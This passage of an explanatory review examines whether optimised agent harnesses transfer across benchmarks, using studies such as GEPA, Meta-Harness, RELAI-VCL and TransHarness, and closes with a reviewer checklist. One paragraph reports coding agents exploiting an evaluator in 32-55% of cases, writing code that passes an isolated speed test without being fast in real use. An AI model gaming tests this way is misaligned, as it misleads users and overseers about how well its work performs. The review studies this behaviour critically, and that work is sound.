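
The rewritten agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three benchmarks. The weather gain is also large but comes from three runs of a single task. The rewritten agent's lead over the engineers' agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. Every agent had the same limit on spending or on the number of steps, so a larger budget does not explain the gains.

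One rewrite fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. This fix may explain part of the rise on the selection tasks, but not the gains on the outside benchmarks.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for evaluator exploitation on a separate set of 38 programming cases, in which code could look fast in an isolated test without being fast in use. The starting agent exploited the test in 55% of cases, the engineers' agent in 39%, and the rewritten agent in 32%. The last two differ by only three cases. The study's main weakness is that a company was testing its own product, and the results on outside benchmarks come from one of its three full runs.

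Optimisers can differ in how well their gains transfer. In the Terminal-Bench study that produced GEPA's 103-line prompt, Wang and colleagues also tested Meta-Harness and their own optimiser, RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Each optimiser ran one round on the first 12 tasks, was tested with 10 new tasks added, and then ran a second round on all 22.

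| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, before round two | Trials passed on the 10 new tasks, before round two | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 10 of 20 | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 7 of 20 | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 14 of 20 | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 13 of 20 | 77.3% |

The trial counts are calculated from the percentages, assuming the results on the first 12 tasks carried over unchanged. Wang and colleagues credit RELAI-VCL's good transfer to its rule against breaking solved tasks. But on the new tasks alone, Meta-Harness, which has no such rule, passed one more trial than RELAI-VCL, and with 20 trials even the lead over the unoptimised agent could be due to chance. The last column does not measure transfer, because all 22 tasks had been used for optimisation by then.

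A larger split of a later Terminal-Bench version gave a less favourable result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, optimised harnesses for three models on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 and tested them on 34 others. The average score was 63.2% both before and after optimisation.

In a separate comparison on the full benchmark, the agents had to judge their own work without access to the unit tests. Optimising the harness gave an average of 67.4%, while spending a similar budget on five independent attempts per task gave 72.3%. The same researchers found large gains in unfamiliar video games, where one model's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent adapted its harness to each game and the researchers scored it on that same game, so the gain is evidence of useful adaptation, not of a harness that works elsewhere.

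A gain on one benchmark can turn into a loss on another. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, used Meta-Harness to improve a coding agent by 2.0 points on one set of tasks, but its score on a different benchmark, DeepSWE, fell by 4.1 points. The new harness turned 12.7% of all DeepSWE runs from failures into successes, and 16.8% from successes into failures. A strong agent, like an already accurate judge whose rubric is edited, has few failures left to fix and many successes that a change can break.

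TransHarness, Xia and colleagues' own method, checks whether a proposed change would interfere too often with runs that were going well. It improved the score in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but the intervals for the gains of its two highest-scoring systems include zero (−2.4 to 8.8 points and −1.1 to 12.4 points). *RRSI* (2026), which restricts both the changes a program may propose and how it selects them, also reports gains on held-out tasks and other benchmarks. When Xia and colleagues ran that method on DeepSWE, the score rose by only 0.3 points.

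### A checklist for reviewers

- **Freeze:** Did the team fix the system, rubric, judge and analysis code before the run, with a dated record?
- **Exposure:** Had anyone read the confirmation cases or seen scores on them?
- **Attempts:** How many candidates did the team try, and how many confirmation runs did it make, including failed and invalid ones?
- **Main result:** Does the report lead with the planned comparison, and does the interval treat related cases as a group?
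- **Gains and losses:** How many cases improved, and how many got worse?
- **Computation:** Did the old version get as many attempts, model calls or tokens as the new one?
- **Shortcuts:** Who searched the new version for rules that fit only this benchmark, and how much of the gain remained without them?
- **Judge:** Did physicians or an independent judge check the new version's answers?
- **Transfer:** Are there separate results for the cases used in tuning, new cases from the same source and cases from another source?
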